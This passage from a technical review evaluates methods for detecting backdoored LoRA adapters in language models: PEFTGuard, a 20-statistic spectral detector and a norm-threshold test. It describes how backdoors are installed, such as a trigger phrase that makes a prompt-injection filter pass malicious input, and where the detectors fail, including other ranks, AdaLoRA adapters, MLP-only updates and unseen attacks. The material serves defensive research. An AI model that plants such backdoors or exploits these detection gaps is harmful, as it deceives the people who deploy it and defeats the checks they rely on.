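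Other results suggest that the signal is widespread. Each of RoBERTa's 12 layers showed some separation in the t-SNE plots, and 100 training adapters were enough to find a useful pattern among a billion numbers. A difference confined to a few entries would probably take more examples to find. The results for adapters that change only q, only k or only v also suggest this, but when an adapter changes only q, its backdoor has to be in the q updates. PEFTGuard's success on such adapters therefore doesn't show whether the q updates would be enough to expose a backdoor in an adapter that also changes v.

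Evidence from other collections supports the idea that size matters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* computes norms of the BA products in rank-16 adapters for a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A norm measures the overall size of a matrix, for instance as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so opposite signs do not cancel. Norms alone separated all the clean adapters from all the backdoored ones. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also reports perfect separation for Llama, Qwen and Gemma adapters, using a small set of geometric and spectral measurements. These were different adapters, so the findings do not establish what PEFTGuard's network uses. A size difference also need not appear in every collection, since average weight size was useless as a score in Huster and colleagues' contest round.

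Even if PEFTGuard relies mainly on the size of the weight update, it is unclear why backdoored adapters would have larger updates. The increase could come from the backdoor mechanism itself, or from fitting training examples whose answers contradict the rest of the data. The second explanation would fit PEFTGuard's success in detecting backdoors that rarely work.

### Comparison with older detectors

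Sun and colleagues compare PEFTGuard with four earlier detectors on two sets of adapters. The first set uses RoBERTa to classify film reviews, with a backdoor installed by the InsertSent attack. The second uses Llama-2-7B and toxic-backdoors-hard, where the model follows instructions and writes free text.

| Detector | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: AUC | Instructions: accuracy | Instructions: AUC |
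|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Miner | 50% | 0.500 | not applicable | not applicable |
| AttenTD | 50% | 0.606 | not applicable | not applicable |
| PICCOLO | 76% | 0.890 | not applicable | not applicable |
| MNTD | 88% | 0.937 | 51% | 0.510 |
| PEFTGuard | 99% | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 |

In their discussion of the film-review results, Sun and colleagues give PEFTGuard's accuracy as 98.33%, not 99%. Both figures are probably correct. The 98.33% is the average over three runs, and its standard deviation fits results of 98%, 98% and 99%. The comparison table uses each method's best result, so it would show 99%.

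PEFTGuard scored far better than T-Miner and AttenTD, but the test conditions favoured it. T-Miner trains a text generator to produce inputs that may contain the trigger, and it was designed for LSTMs, an older kind of network. AttenTD inserts candidate trigger words and looks for unusual patterns of attention, so it is likely to miss the trigger in InsertSent, which is a whole sentence. Sun and colleagues offer both mismatches as explanations for the poor scores. A test on the single-word triggers of RIPPLES would have given AttenTD a better chance.

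The detectors also relied on different information. PICCOLO searches for words to which the suspect model is unusually sensitive, and it does not need hundreds of examples of the attack. PEFTGuard was trained on adapters with the same base model, dataset and trigger sentence as those in the test. A defender who already knew that much about the attack would have little need to search for a trigger. However, PICCOLO and T-Miner can give the defender a candidate trigger to test, whereas PEFTGuard outputs only a label.

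MNTD is the fairest comparison because it too is a meta-classifier. Sun and colleagues adapted it to language models by using the last layer's hidden state, the vector from which a model computes its output, as the response to each query. It did reasonably well on film reviews but was close to guessing on instructions, at 51%. One explanation is that a backdoored model behaves like a benign one unless the trigger is present, and MNTD's learned queries did not resemble the trigger, a sentence about Manchester United. In that case, the weights would contain evidence of the backdoor that is missing from the model's responses to ordinary inputs. But the 51% could also partly reflect a poor adaptation. Optimising queries is much harder through a 7-billion-parameter model than through the small networks for which Xu and colleagues designed MNTD, and Sun and colleagues give few details of how they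 tuned it.

None of the four baselines classifies the weights. The comparison therefore supports training on labelled weights when the attack is known, but it does not show that detection requires a convolutional network with a billion inputs. A logistic regression on 64 norms, one for each weight update, would have been an informative baseline and needed little compute.

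## Detectors that use a few statistics of the weight update

Some detectors reduce each weight update to a few numbers before classifying it. This discards nearly all the detail in the billion-number array that PEFTGuard uses, but a very simple classifier can process what remains. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe each adapter with 20 numbers, so their classifier learns only 20 coefficients, one for each number, and a constant.

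### From the update to its singular values

Most of the 20 numbers come from the singular values of the update matrix. An update of rank r maps r perpendicular input directions to r perpendicular output directions. Each input direction has a singular value, the factor by which the matrix scales the length of a vector pointing that way. The singular values are numbered from largest to smallest as σ1, σ2, and so on. If σ1 is far larger than the others, the update mostly adds a vector in one fixed direction to the output, in proportion to a single feature of the input.

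In Llama-3.2-3B, the q update has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, but at rank 16 it has at most 16 singular values above zero. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues find them without decomposing the large matrix:

1. Factor B into Q_B R_B, where the columns of Q_B are perpendicular and have length 1, and R_B has r rows and r columns.
2. Factor the transpose of A in the same way, into Q_A R_A.
3. Multiply R_B by the transpose of R_A. The result is a core matrix, M, with r rows and r columns.

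The update ΔW is then Q_B M Q_Aᵀ. The two Q matrices only set the directions in which the update acts, and M alone determines how much it stretches its input, so M has the same non-zero singular values as ΔW. At rank 16, M has 256 entries, compared with 9.4 million in the full q update.

Singular values don't depend on the direction of an update, which is an advantage because the direction depends heavily on the random seed. Two adapters can have similar singular values even when their entries have little in common. The singular values also stay the same if a different B and A give the same product BA.

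### Five numbers for each matrix

For each of the q, k, v and o updates, the detector computes five statistics:

- the largest singular value, σ1
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ1² + … + σr²), which equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW
- the energy share, σ1 / (σ1 + … + σr)
- the entropy, −Σ πj log πj, where πj is the share of the total that σj holds
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

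Three invented updates of rank 4 show how the first four behave:

| Singular values | Largest | Frobenius norm | Energy share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 5.48 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 8 | 10.95 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 8 | 8.09 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Doubling every singular value doubles the largest value and the norm but leaves the energy share and entropy unchanged, because those two depend only on the values' relative sizes. Entropy is highest when all the singular values are equal (log 4, or 1.39, at rank 4) and falls towards zero as one value becomes much larger than the rest.

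Kurtosis also does not depend on the overall size of the update, and it tends to be higher when the update is concentrated in fewer directions. If the vectors that make up an update have normally distributed entries, an update with a single direction has a kurtosis of about 9, while one with 16 equally strong directions has about 3.4, close to the 3 of a normal distribution. Kurtosis can also rise because a few rows or columns of the update are unusually large, which cannot be seen from the singular values alone.

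The detector standardises each of the 20 numbers by subtracting its average over the training adapters and dividing by its standard deviation. A logistic regression then turns them into a score between 0 and 1.

A combination of statistics can separate backdoored adapters from benign ones even when no single statistic can. If the first two rows of the table were benign adapters and the third a backdoored one, the largest singular value could not separate them, because it is 8 in both the second and third rows. No threshold on the norm would work either, because the backdoored adapter's norm of 8.09 lies between the two benign norms. But the largest singular value minus 0.8 times the norm is about −0.4 and −0.8 for the benign adapters and 1.5 for the backdoored one.

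### Why a backdoor might concentrate the update

The detector is based on the hypothesis that a backdoor concentrates the weight update in a few directions. A rule such as "if the input contains 'cf', output 'HACKED'" needs little more than one direction that detects the trigger and one that promotes the payload, whereas an ordinary task requires many different responses to many different inputs. If the rule dominates the update, the energy share should rise and the entropy should fall.

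Some of the support that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite is indirect. They point to earlier work in which poisoned training examples stood out in a network's internal representations, which are not its weights. They also cite *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, in which Luong and Chen study the reverse problem, where a backdoor already in the base model survives LoRA training on clean data. Luong and Chen attribute this to updates whose singular values are too small and whose directions still overlap with those sensitive to the trigger. Their finding makes it sensible to examine the spectrum, but it doesn't establish that installing a backdoor concentrates an update.

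In a more direct experiment on Llama, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest output direction of each adapter's o update and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. They recorded the position of the first token resembling "HACK", or 21 if there was none. Benign adapters averaged 21.0. Backdoored adapters averaged 20.35 at a poisoning rate of 1%, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%. With enough poisoning, the payload appears in the dominant direction. At 1% it is almost always absent from the list, so a detector that catches those adapters must be using some other difference.

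### The test on three base models

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built the same collection of adapters for each of three small base models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B, and trained a separate detector for each model. Each calibration set has 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters. They trained 50 benign adapters on each of eight datasets, which cover instructions, reasoning, question answering, code and film review classification. Half of the backdoored adapters have the trigger "cf" and half have the phrase "Important update:", with poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. They fitted the classifier on a random 80% of the calibration adapters and chose its threshold using the other 20%.

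The test set for each model has 50 benign and 50 backdoored adapters. Every detector labelled all 100 correctly, with an AUC of 1.00. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reported score gap, apparently the distance between the highest benign and the lowest backdoored score, was 0.495 for Qwen, 0.578 for Llama and 0.779 for Gemma.

An earlier version did slightly worse. The abstract of *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, as listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, covers only Llama-3.2-3B and reports 97% accuracy with less than 2% false positives on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. If the 97% refers to all 500 adapters, the detector made about 15 errors, of which fewer than 8 could be false positives, so it missed at least 8 or so of the 100 backdoors. The two titles belong to one project, so the perfect separation reported under either title is a single finding.

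To find out which statistics matter, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored the calibration adapters with one number at a time. The table gives the AUC of each statistic, averaged over q, k, v and o:

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 |
| Energy share | **0.832** | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Entropy | 0.820 | 0.748 | **0.823** |
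| Kurtosis | 0.831 | **0.979** | 0.786 |

On all three models, the statistics that ignore the update's overall size detect backdoors much better than the two that measure it. One likely reason is that the benign adapters were trained on eight datasets that differ in length and difficulty, so their updates vary in size, which could hide any increase caused by a backdoor.

These figures are weaker evidence for the concentration hypothesis than they seem. Whenever an AUC fell below 0.5, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues replaced it with 1 minus its value, because the direction of the difference can change from model to model. An AUC of 0.832 for the energy share therefore means that the two groups differ, but not that the backdoored adapters have the higher share. Also, the best statistic for Llama is kurtosis, which only partly measures concentration.

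The detectors also rely on different matrices. The coefficients are largest for v on Qwen, spread over q, o and k on Llama, and concentrated on q and v on Gemma. These rankings are somewhat uncertain because four of the five statistics come from the same singular values. They overlap so much that a regression can divide the coefficients between them in several ways and still give nearly the same scores.

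### One layer and two triggers

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues write that they apply LoRA at layer 21 to the four attention matrices, and their appendix contrasts that layer with "non-finetuned layers". The adapters therefore appear to change only one layer. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, and people usually adapt all of them. In a single-layer adapter, everything the model learns, including the backdoor, has to fit into four updates. An ordinary adapter could spread the backdoor over dozens of updates or put it mainly in other layers, and nobody has tested whether the backdoor could still be detected from the four updates at layer 21.

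A sweep over layers and ranks suggests that the choice of layer matters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combined four measures of how far apart the groups are, including the AUC and accuracy of a simple diagnostic classifier. They rescaled each measure so that the worst setting tried scored 0 and the best scored 1, then averaged the four. At rank 16, the combined score was 0.27 for layer 3, 0.07 for layer 9, 0.79 for layer 21 and 0.74 for layer 27. Changing the rank at layer 21 had less effect, with scores of 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32.

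Because of the rescaling, 0.07 means only that layer 9 was close to the worst setting on all four measures, and backdoors there may still be detectable. The sweep indicates where the signal is strong, but it does not show whether the 20-number detector works at the other settings, because its accuracy there is not reported.

The calibration and test sets share both triggers, and the experiment on "HACK" tokens suggests that they also share the payload. The test adapters are new in that they come from different random seeds, so the 100% result applies to new instances of attacks already used in calibration. It would have been easy to run a stricter test with the same adapters by calibrating on "cf" alone and testing on "Important update:", then doing the reverse.

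Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also give no attack success rates, so it is unclear how many of the backdoors work. A backdoor may not work in an adapter that changes only one layer and was trained on 1% poisoned data. The paper doesn't list the datasets behind the poisoned adapters either. If they came from fewer datasets than the benign ones, part of the difference between the two groups could be due to task. Task can't explain all of it, because the benign test adapters cover four datasets and none was flagged, but it could have made detection easier.

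### A threshold on a single norm statistic

An even simpler detector, from Travis Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, uses no classifier. It computes one number for each adapter and flags the adapter if that number exceeds the highest value among known clean adapters. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

Lelle's adapters turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a developer's instructions to a language model. The filter labels each input "INJECTION" or "BENIGN". The clean training set has 546 examples. To add a backdoor, Lelle copies some of the injections, puts the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy, labels the copies "BENIGN" and adds them to the training set. An attacker who knows the phrase can then get a malicious prompt past the filter.

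Lelle trained 30 poisoned adapters, three for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24, or 2.7% to 4.2% of the training set. Average attack success rises from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 94% with 24, so the collection includes weak and strong backdoors. Lelle compares them with four clean adapters. All the adapters have rank 16 and change the q, k, v and o matrices and the MLP block's gate, up and down matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, which makes 196 updates per adapter.

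For each update, Lelle divides the Frobenius norm of BA by the square root of its number of entries:

f = ‖BA‖ / √(input size × output size)

For each weight matrix, f is the root mean square of the entries in its update, which makes large and small matrices comparable. The detection statistic is the standard deviation of f over the 196 updates, so it is high when some matrices have changed much more than others. Lelle tried 19 statistics, and this was the only one with an AUC of 1.000. The average of f over the MLP updates reached 0.992, which means that it ranked one of the 120 pairs of a poisoned and a clean adapter in the wrong order.

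The clean adapters score only slightly below the poisoned ones, at 1.024 to 1.052 against 1.062 to 1.119 in units of 0.0001. The gap between the groups is 0.010, about a third of the 0.028 spread of the clean scores, although Lelle describes it as about ten times that spread. With only four clean adapters, the threshold is also uncertain. A fifth trained the same way with a new seed would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above the other four, and so above the threshold. The result is also fragile across model sizes. A comment on the Hugging Face page of *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports an AUC of 0.65 for the same statistic on the 7B model of the same family, and 1.000 again at 14B.

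Lelle gives the number of poisoned adapters as 30 in most places but as 40 in one table's caption. The 40 probably include adapters from a preliminary sweep, since that table also has entries for 3, 5, 10, 25 and 50 poisoned examples, which are outside the range used for the 30 adapters.

Of those extra adapters, the ones with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples have no working backdoor, with attack success between 0% and 1.7%, yet they score 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the clean maximum. The four adapters with 15 poisoned examples score between 1.072 and 1.086, lower than the one with 5, although their backdoors work part of the time. The statistic therefore responds to poisoned training but does not measure how strong the backdoor is. PEFTGuard similarly flags adapters whose backdoors rarely fire.

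### Size, concentration and what else changes them

In Lelle's adapters, poisoning enlarges the MLP updates more than the attention updates. The typical entry grows by 2.9% in the gate matrices, 2.6% in the up matrices and 1.9% in the down matrices, but only by 0.4% to 1.4% in the attention matrices (q, k, v and o). The gate and up updates are already the largest in clean adapters, so poisoning widens the differences between matrices. The average over the seven kinds of matrix rises by 1.7%, while the standard deviation between them rises by about 6%, which helps explain why the standard deviation is the better detector here.

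The matrices that grow most are not the ones that matter most to the backdoor. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on triggered prompts while replacing the outputs of one kind of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the down outputs in layers 18 to 21 cut attack success from 73% to 3%, and replacing the gate outputs in layers 17 to 20 cut it to 10%. No replacement of v outputs brought it below 47%. The experiment used one poisoned adapter, one clean adapter and 30 prompts, so the exact order could change with other adapters. But it is a reason to treat the norms as a side effect of poisoned training and not as a measure of which matrices the backdoor depends on.

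Lelle also concludes, too strongly, that the data "decisively" reject the idea that a backdoor is concentrated in a few singular directions. The reason given is that several measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. But entropy, the statistic that works best for Gemma in the other study, was lower in the poisoned adapters, as expected if the backdoor is concentrated. Its AUC was 0.808 over all updates and 0.917 over the MLP updates. With four clean adapters, differences between these AUCs are hard to interpret anyway.

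The two studies differ on norms, which are the weakest statistics for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues and the strongest for Lelle. The difference could come from the adapters each study used. Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters share a task, a training set and a recipe, apart from the added examples, so a 2% or 3% increase in the norms is visible. That increase would probably not be visible among adapters for eight different datasets. Norms would vary still more on a public hub, where people also choose their own learning rates and training lengths. Neither study used PADBench, so their results don't show whether a few statistics work as well as PEFTGuard on the same adapters.

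Spectral statistics also vary with harmless differences in training. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, studied adapters trained with DPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. A logistic regression on spectral summaries of the updates separated every pair of training objectives with an AUC of 1.00, and a separate analysis of the full updates found that training length was the second-largest source of variation. Adapters trained with other methods needed their own calibration. A backdoor detector that uses these statistics could therefore flag a benign adapter because it was trained for longer or for an objective missing from the calibration set.

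## Other ranks, target modules and adapter types

Adapters on a public hub also differ in rank, target modules and LoRA variant. To screen them all, a hub needs either a detector that works on settings it wasn't trained on or a separate detector for each setting.

Current advice favours small ranks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rank 8 for simple tasks, 16 as a general default and 32 to 64 for complex work such as mathematics, with diminishing returns from 128 upwards. The adapters in *LoRazor* (2026), a study of serving many adapters at once, all have rank 8, while the default in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) is 64. Companies also run adapters of different ranks side by side. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) uses eight hours of requests to five such adapters in production.

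Practice varies more on target modules. Hugging Face's widely used PEFT library adapts q and v by default, but its "all-linear" setting adapts every linear layer, including those in the MLP block, according to the *PEFT documentation*. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* adapts all linear layers. *LoRazor* tried q and v, attention only, and attention plus MLP, then kept the best adapter for each task. None of this evidence comes from a count of uploaded adapters, but PADBench's default rank of 256 is probably far above what most people use, and adapters with MLP updates are probably common.

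### Rank

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on rank-256 adapters for Llama-2-7B and tested it, without retraining, on eight other ranks.

| Rank of the test adapters | Detection accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.67% | 1.000 |
| 16 | 100.00% | 1.000 |
| 32 | 99.33% | 1.000 |
| 64 | 100.00% | 1.000 |
| 128 | 98.67% | 0.998 |
| 256 (training rank) | 100.00% | 1.000 |
| 512 | 98.99% | 0.999 |
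| 1,024 | 98.67% | 0.995 |
| 2,048 | 96.00% | 0.995 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that performance declines above rank 256, but the evidence for a decline below rank 2,048 is weak, since accuracy at 1,024 is the same as at 8 and 128. Rank 2,048 also has little practical importance, because for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, A and B together have as many parameters as the matrix itself, so the adapter saves none over full fine-tuning. Ranks 8 to 64 matter much more to a hub, and the classifier made about six errors in 1,200 classifications at those ranks.

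This result also makes it less likely that PEFTGuard only recognises the random starting values of A, which remains possible because PADBench doesn't document its seeds. An A with 8 rows can't start out the same as an A with 256, so a classifier that relied on those values would probably have failed at other ranks.

The norm statistic in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* works less well at other ranks. At ranks 8 and 32, Lelle trained three clean adapters and three with 25 poisoned examples each, keeping the other settings fixed. The table gives the statistic in units of 0.0001 and uses the threshold of 1.052 that Lelle set at rank 16.

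| Rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | Clean flagged | Poisoned flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Within each rank, every poisoned adapter scores above every clean one, so the AUC is 1.000. This holds even at rank 8, where the backdoors work on only 53% of triggered prompts, compared with 100% at rank 32. But the rank-16 threshold misses every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flags every clean one at rank 32, so its accuracy is 50% at both ranks. In a pool with equal numbers of clean and poisoned adapters at each of the three ranks, the AUC would be only 0.67, because every clean rank-32 adapter scores above every poisoned adapter of a lower rank.

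With three adapters in each group, a useless statistic would still separate the groups perfectly, in the expected direction, one time in 20. But Lelle had already chosen this statistic at rank 16, and it worked at both new ranks, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Why a norm changes with rank

The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and the matching row of A. If the pieces have equal size and point in unrelated directions, their squared norms add up, so doubling the rank multiplies the norm of BA by √2, or about 1.41. In Lelle's clean adapters, the statistic grows by a factor of about 1.3 from rank 8 to 16 and about 1.2 from rank 16 to 32. Poisoning changes it by only a few per cent, much less than doubling the rank does.

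The constant α/r is a second complication, because the model applies (α/r)BA but Lelle's formula measures BA alone. Lelle trained with α = 16, so the constant is 2 at rank 8, 1 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 32. Multiplying the statistic by this constant doesn't make the ranks comparable. The clean values become 1.55 to 1.63 at rank 8 and about 0.63 to 0.64 at rank 32, so the rank-16 threshold flags every clean adapter at rank 8 and misses every poisoned one at rank 32. Dividing the statistic by √r overcorrects in the same direction. Lelle suggests developing a rank-independent version of the statistic, but these two obvious candidates fail on Lelle's figures.

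Papers also differ in how they choose α. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) keeps α at 32 for ranks from 1 to 256, so the scaling constant α/r falls from 32 to 1/8. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) sets α to twice the rank, which keeps the constant at 2. At rank 256, the two constants differ by a factor of 16. A third convention divides α by √r, because dividing by r shrinks the update too much at high ranks. A defender therefore can't predict the size of BA from an adapter's rank.

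Statistics that ignore overall size avoid the problem with α but still depend on the rank. The largest singular value's share of the total can't fall below 1/r, and the entropy of the singular values can't exceed log r, which is 2.08 at rank 8, 2.77 at rank 16 and 3.47 at rank 32. A detector calibrated at rank 16 could therefore flag a benign rank-8 adapter as suspiciously concentrated. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured the separation within each rank, so their rank sweep doesn't show how serious this problem is.

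It is less clear why PEFTGuard still works so well. Its network may use a pattern that doesn't depend much on the size of the weights, or the clean and poisoned adapters in PADBench may be further apart. Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters differ by about 1% at their closest, so a shift of 20% or 30% ruins detection, but it would have little effect if poisoning doubled the norm. Sun and colleagues list the rank of each set in PADBench but not α, and they don't report norms, so their results fit either explanation.

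### Calibrating for each rank

Lelle's remedy is to set a separate threshold for each rank, using clean adapters of that rank. This is feasible because an adapter normally comes with a configuration file. A sample file from Hugging Face lists the rank, α, the target modules and whether the adapter uses the √r convention. The defender can also check the rank against the shapes of A and B.

The number of adapters a defender must train depends on how many settings they want to cover. Four common ranks and three common choices of target modules already make 12 combinations for each base model. If PEFTGuard needed a new classifier for each combination, and each classifier took 140 labelled adapters, as in its smallest successful experiment, the defender would have to train 1,680 adapters. Because PEFTGuard transfers between ranks, the defender would need only one set of adapters for each choice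 of target modules, or 420 in total.

The defender can compute Lelle's threshold from clean adapters alone, but needs many of them. For a new clean adapter to have only a 1% chance of exceeding the highest known clean score, the defender needs 99 clean adapters for each setting. Some uploads will not match any of these settings, because the configuration file allows a different rank and α for each matrix.

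### Target modules

PEFTGuard reached 100% accuracy on each of six choices of attention matrices, with a separate classifier trained for each choice. This shows that a classifier can separate the backdoored and benign adapters when the training and test adapters change the same matrices. Sun and colleagues did not test whether one classifier would work for several choices.

The network's input shape is one obstacle to testing a classifier on adapters with other target modules. An adapter for q alone gives an array of 32 sheets, one for each layer of Llama-2-7B, while an adapter for q and v gives 64 and one for q, k, v and o gives 128. A convolution that spans all the sheets has coefficients for a fixed number of them, so it can't process an array with a different number. But adapters for q alone, k alone and v alone give arrays of the same shape, so a classifier trained on one type could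 have been tested on the others without changing the network. This test would have shown whether poisoned training leaves a similar pattern in different matrices.

One way to handle adapters that target different modules is to reserve a place for every matrix and fill the unused ones with zeros. The zeros are exact, since an adapter's update is zero for any matrix it doesn't target. But the network would need training adapters with many combinations of modules, or it might learn to associate the zeros with clean or backdoored adapters. Including the MLP block would also make the arrays very large. Llama-2-7B's MLP matrices measure 11,008 × 4,096, and the updates for all seven matrices in 32 layers come to about 6.5 billion numbers, nearly as many as the model has weights. Five spectral statistics for each of the seven kinds of matrix would come to only 35 numbers.

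### What attention-only detectors miss

PEFTGuard and the 20-number detector were built to read only attention updates. If an adapter changes only the MLP block, they have no input and miss any backdoor in it. If an adapter changes both the attention and MLP blocks, the attention updates may still contain some trace of the backdoor. Lelle's adapters, which change all seven kinds of matrix, indicate how much. The table shows how much larger the typical entry of each update is in poisoned adapters than in clean ones, for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

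| Matrix | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 2.16% | 0.87% | 1.79% |
| k | 1.42% | 1.14% | 1.49% |
| v | 0.03% | 0.40% | 2.03% |
| o | 1.89% | 1.40% | 2.11% |
| gate (MLP) | **4.55%** | **2.91%** | **2.59%** |
| up (MLP) | 3.24% | 2.61% | 1.63% |
| down (MLP) | 2.47% | 1.87% | 1.50% |

The gate updates grow most at every rank. An MLP update also grows most in Lelle's adapters for two other base models (up in Qwen 2.5 7B and gate in Llama 3.2 1B). Lelle also writes that poisoning enlarges the MLP updates more than the attention updates at all three ranks. This is clear at ranks 8 and 16, where the MLP updates grow about 2.5 times as much on average. But at rank 32 both averages are 1.9%, and the up and down updates grow less than those of q, v and o.

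A detector limited to attention updates would lose some accuracy on these adapters but would still work. The average norm of the attention updates orders 8 of 9 pairs correctly at rank 8, 108 of 120 at rank 16 and all 9 at rank 32. The average norm of the MLP updates orders every pair correctly except one at rank 16.

The backdoor seems to depend more on the MLP block than on attention. In the replacement experiment described earlier, Lelle tried all 25 groups of four neighbouring layers. Attack success fell from 0.733 to below 0.30 in 13 groups for down, 6 for gate and none for v. But v was the only attention matrix tested, so the result doesn't rule out a role for q, k or o.

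However, a backdoor doesn't need the MLP block. PADBench's adapters change only attention, and most of those for Llama-2-7B at the default rank have attack success above 0.9. Training seems to put the backdoor wherever the target modules allow it. In PADBench the attention updates have to hold the entire backdoor, so PEFTGuard may have learned a signal that is weaker when the MLP block can hold part of it. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Lelle tested this, but a test would be simple. One could train all-linear adapters for Llama-2-7B and run the existing classifier on only their q and v updates, which would have the right input shape.

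### Other types of adapter

Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on four variants of LoRA. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier trained on the variant itself.

| Test adapters | Rank | Accuracy, trained on LoRA | AUC, trained on LoRA | Accuracy, trained on the same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 256 | 100.00% | 1.000 | 100.00% |
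| QLoRA | 256 | 100.00% | 1.000 | 99.67% |
| LoRA+ | 8 | 99.00% | 1.000 | 100.00% |
| DoRA | 256 | 99.33% | 1.000 | 98.00% |
| AdaLoRA | 8 | 50.00% | 0.000 | 100.00% |

The good results on QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA are unsurprising, because all three train an ordinary pair of matrices, B and A. DoRA's separate magnitudes are not part of the product BA, so PEFTGuard presumably ignores them.

On AdaLoRA, the classifier had an AUC of 0 in all three training runs, meaning that every backdoored adapter scored lower than every benign one. The classifier therefore separates the two groups perfectly, but its scores are reversed.

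Since its accuracy was 50%, the classifier must have given every AdaLoRA adapter the same label, though Sun and colleagues don't report which. When the order of the scores is fully reversed, a threshold between the two groups makes every label wrong, for an accuracy of 0%. The accuracy reaches 50% only if all the scores lie on the same side of the threshold. A hub that used this classifier would either accept every AdaLoRA backdoor or reject every AdaLoRA upload.

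Reversing the scores would rank the adapters perfectly, but a defender would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know to reverse them. A defender with enough of those could more simply train a new classifier, which works perfectly.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the cause is AdaLoRA's changing rank, which may produce a different backdoor pattern than a fixed rank does. AdaLoRA writes the update as PΛQ, where the diagonal matrix Λ holds one value for each direction. During training, AdaLoRA removes the directions that seem least important, so some matrices end up with a higher rank than others. A sample configuration from Hugging Face starts at rank 32 and has a target rank of 8.

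The classifier separates backdoored from clean AdaLoRA adapters perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Low rank alone can't explain this, since the same classifier does well on LoRA and LoRA+ at rank 8. The AdaLoRA backdoors are also very weak, but a weak trace should make the two groups hard to separate and bring the AUC close to 0.5.

AdaLoRA also starts training from different values. Ordinary LoRA sets B to zero, whereas AdaLoRA gives P and Q random values and sets Λ to zero. AdaLoRA then adds a penalty that keeps the directions in P and Q close to perpendicular. Sun and colleagues don't explain how they combined the three matrices into one update. If they multiplied only the outer two, the product the network received still included the directions AdaLoRA had removed. Any of these differences could make a feature that is larger in backdoored LoRA adapters smaller in backdoored AdaLoRA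 ones.

Training AdaLoRA adapters with the same initial and target rank would test whether the changing rank causes the reversed order. These adapters keep the three-matrix form and the penalty but have no directions to remove, so if the order were still reversed, the changing rank would not be the cause. Until the cause is known, a defender can avoid the error by checking the adapter type in the configuration file and sending AdaLoRA uploads to a separate classifier.

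## Attacks and datasets the detector has not seen

A defender can read an adapter's rank and target modules from its configuration file, but not the attack used. Sun and colleagues therefore tested PEFTGuard on attacks that were missing from its training set. They used the four AG News attacks, whose triggers are a rare word (RIPPLES), a fixed sentence (InsertSent), a sentence structure (Syntactic) and a biblical style (StyleBkd).

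### Training on a single attack

Sun and colleagues trained one classifier on each attack and tested it on all four. Each cell gives the detection accuracy and the AUC.

| Trained on | Tested on InsertSent | Tested on RIPPLES | Tested on Syntactic | Tested on StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 98.33% / 0.996 | 54.33% / 0.851 | 54.33% / 0.892 | 64.33% / 0.965 |
| RIPPLES | 50.00% / 0.670 | 100.00% / 1.000 | 50.00% / 0.722 | 50.00% / 0.662 |
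| Syntactic | 61.33% / 0.845 | 56.67% / 0.828 | 99.33% / 0.998 | 95.33% / 0.986 |
| StyleBkd | 50.00% / 0.718 | 50.00% / 0.795 | 50.00% / 0.849 | 100.00% / 1.000 |

On unfamiliar attacks, accuracy is between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 cases. Nearly all the errors must be missed backdoors, because the four attacks share one group of 250 benign adapters. Each classifier labels these adapters almost perfectly when tested on its own attack, so it should also label them correctly in the other tests. An accuracy of 50% then means the classifier flags none of the 50 backdoored adapters. At 54.33% it catches about 4 of them, at 64.33% about 14, and at 95.33% about 45.

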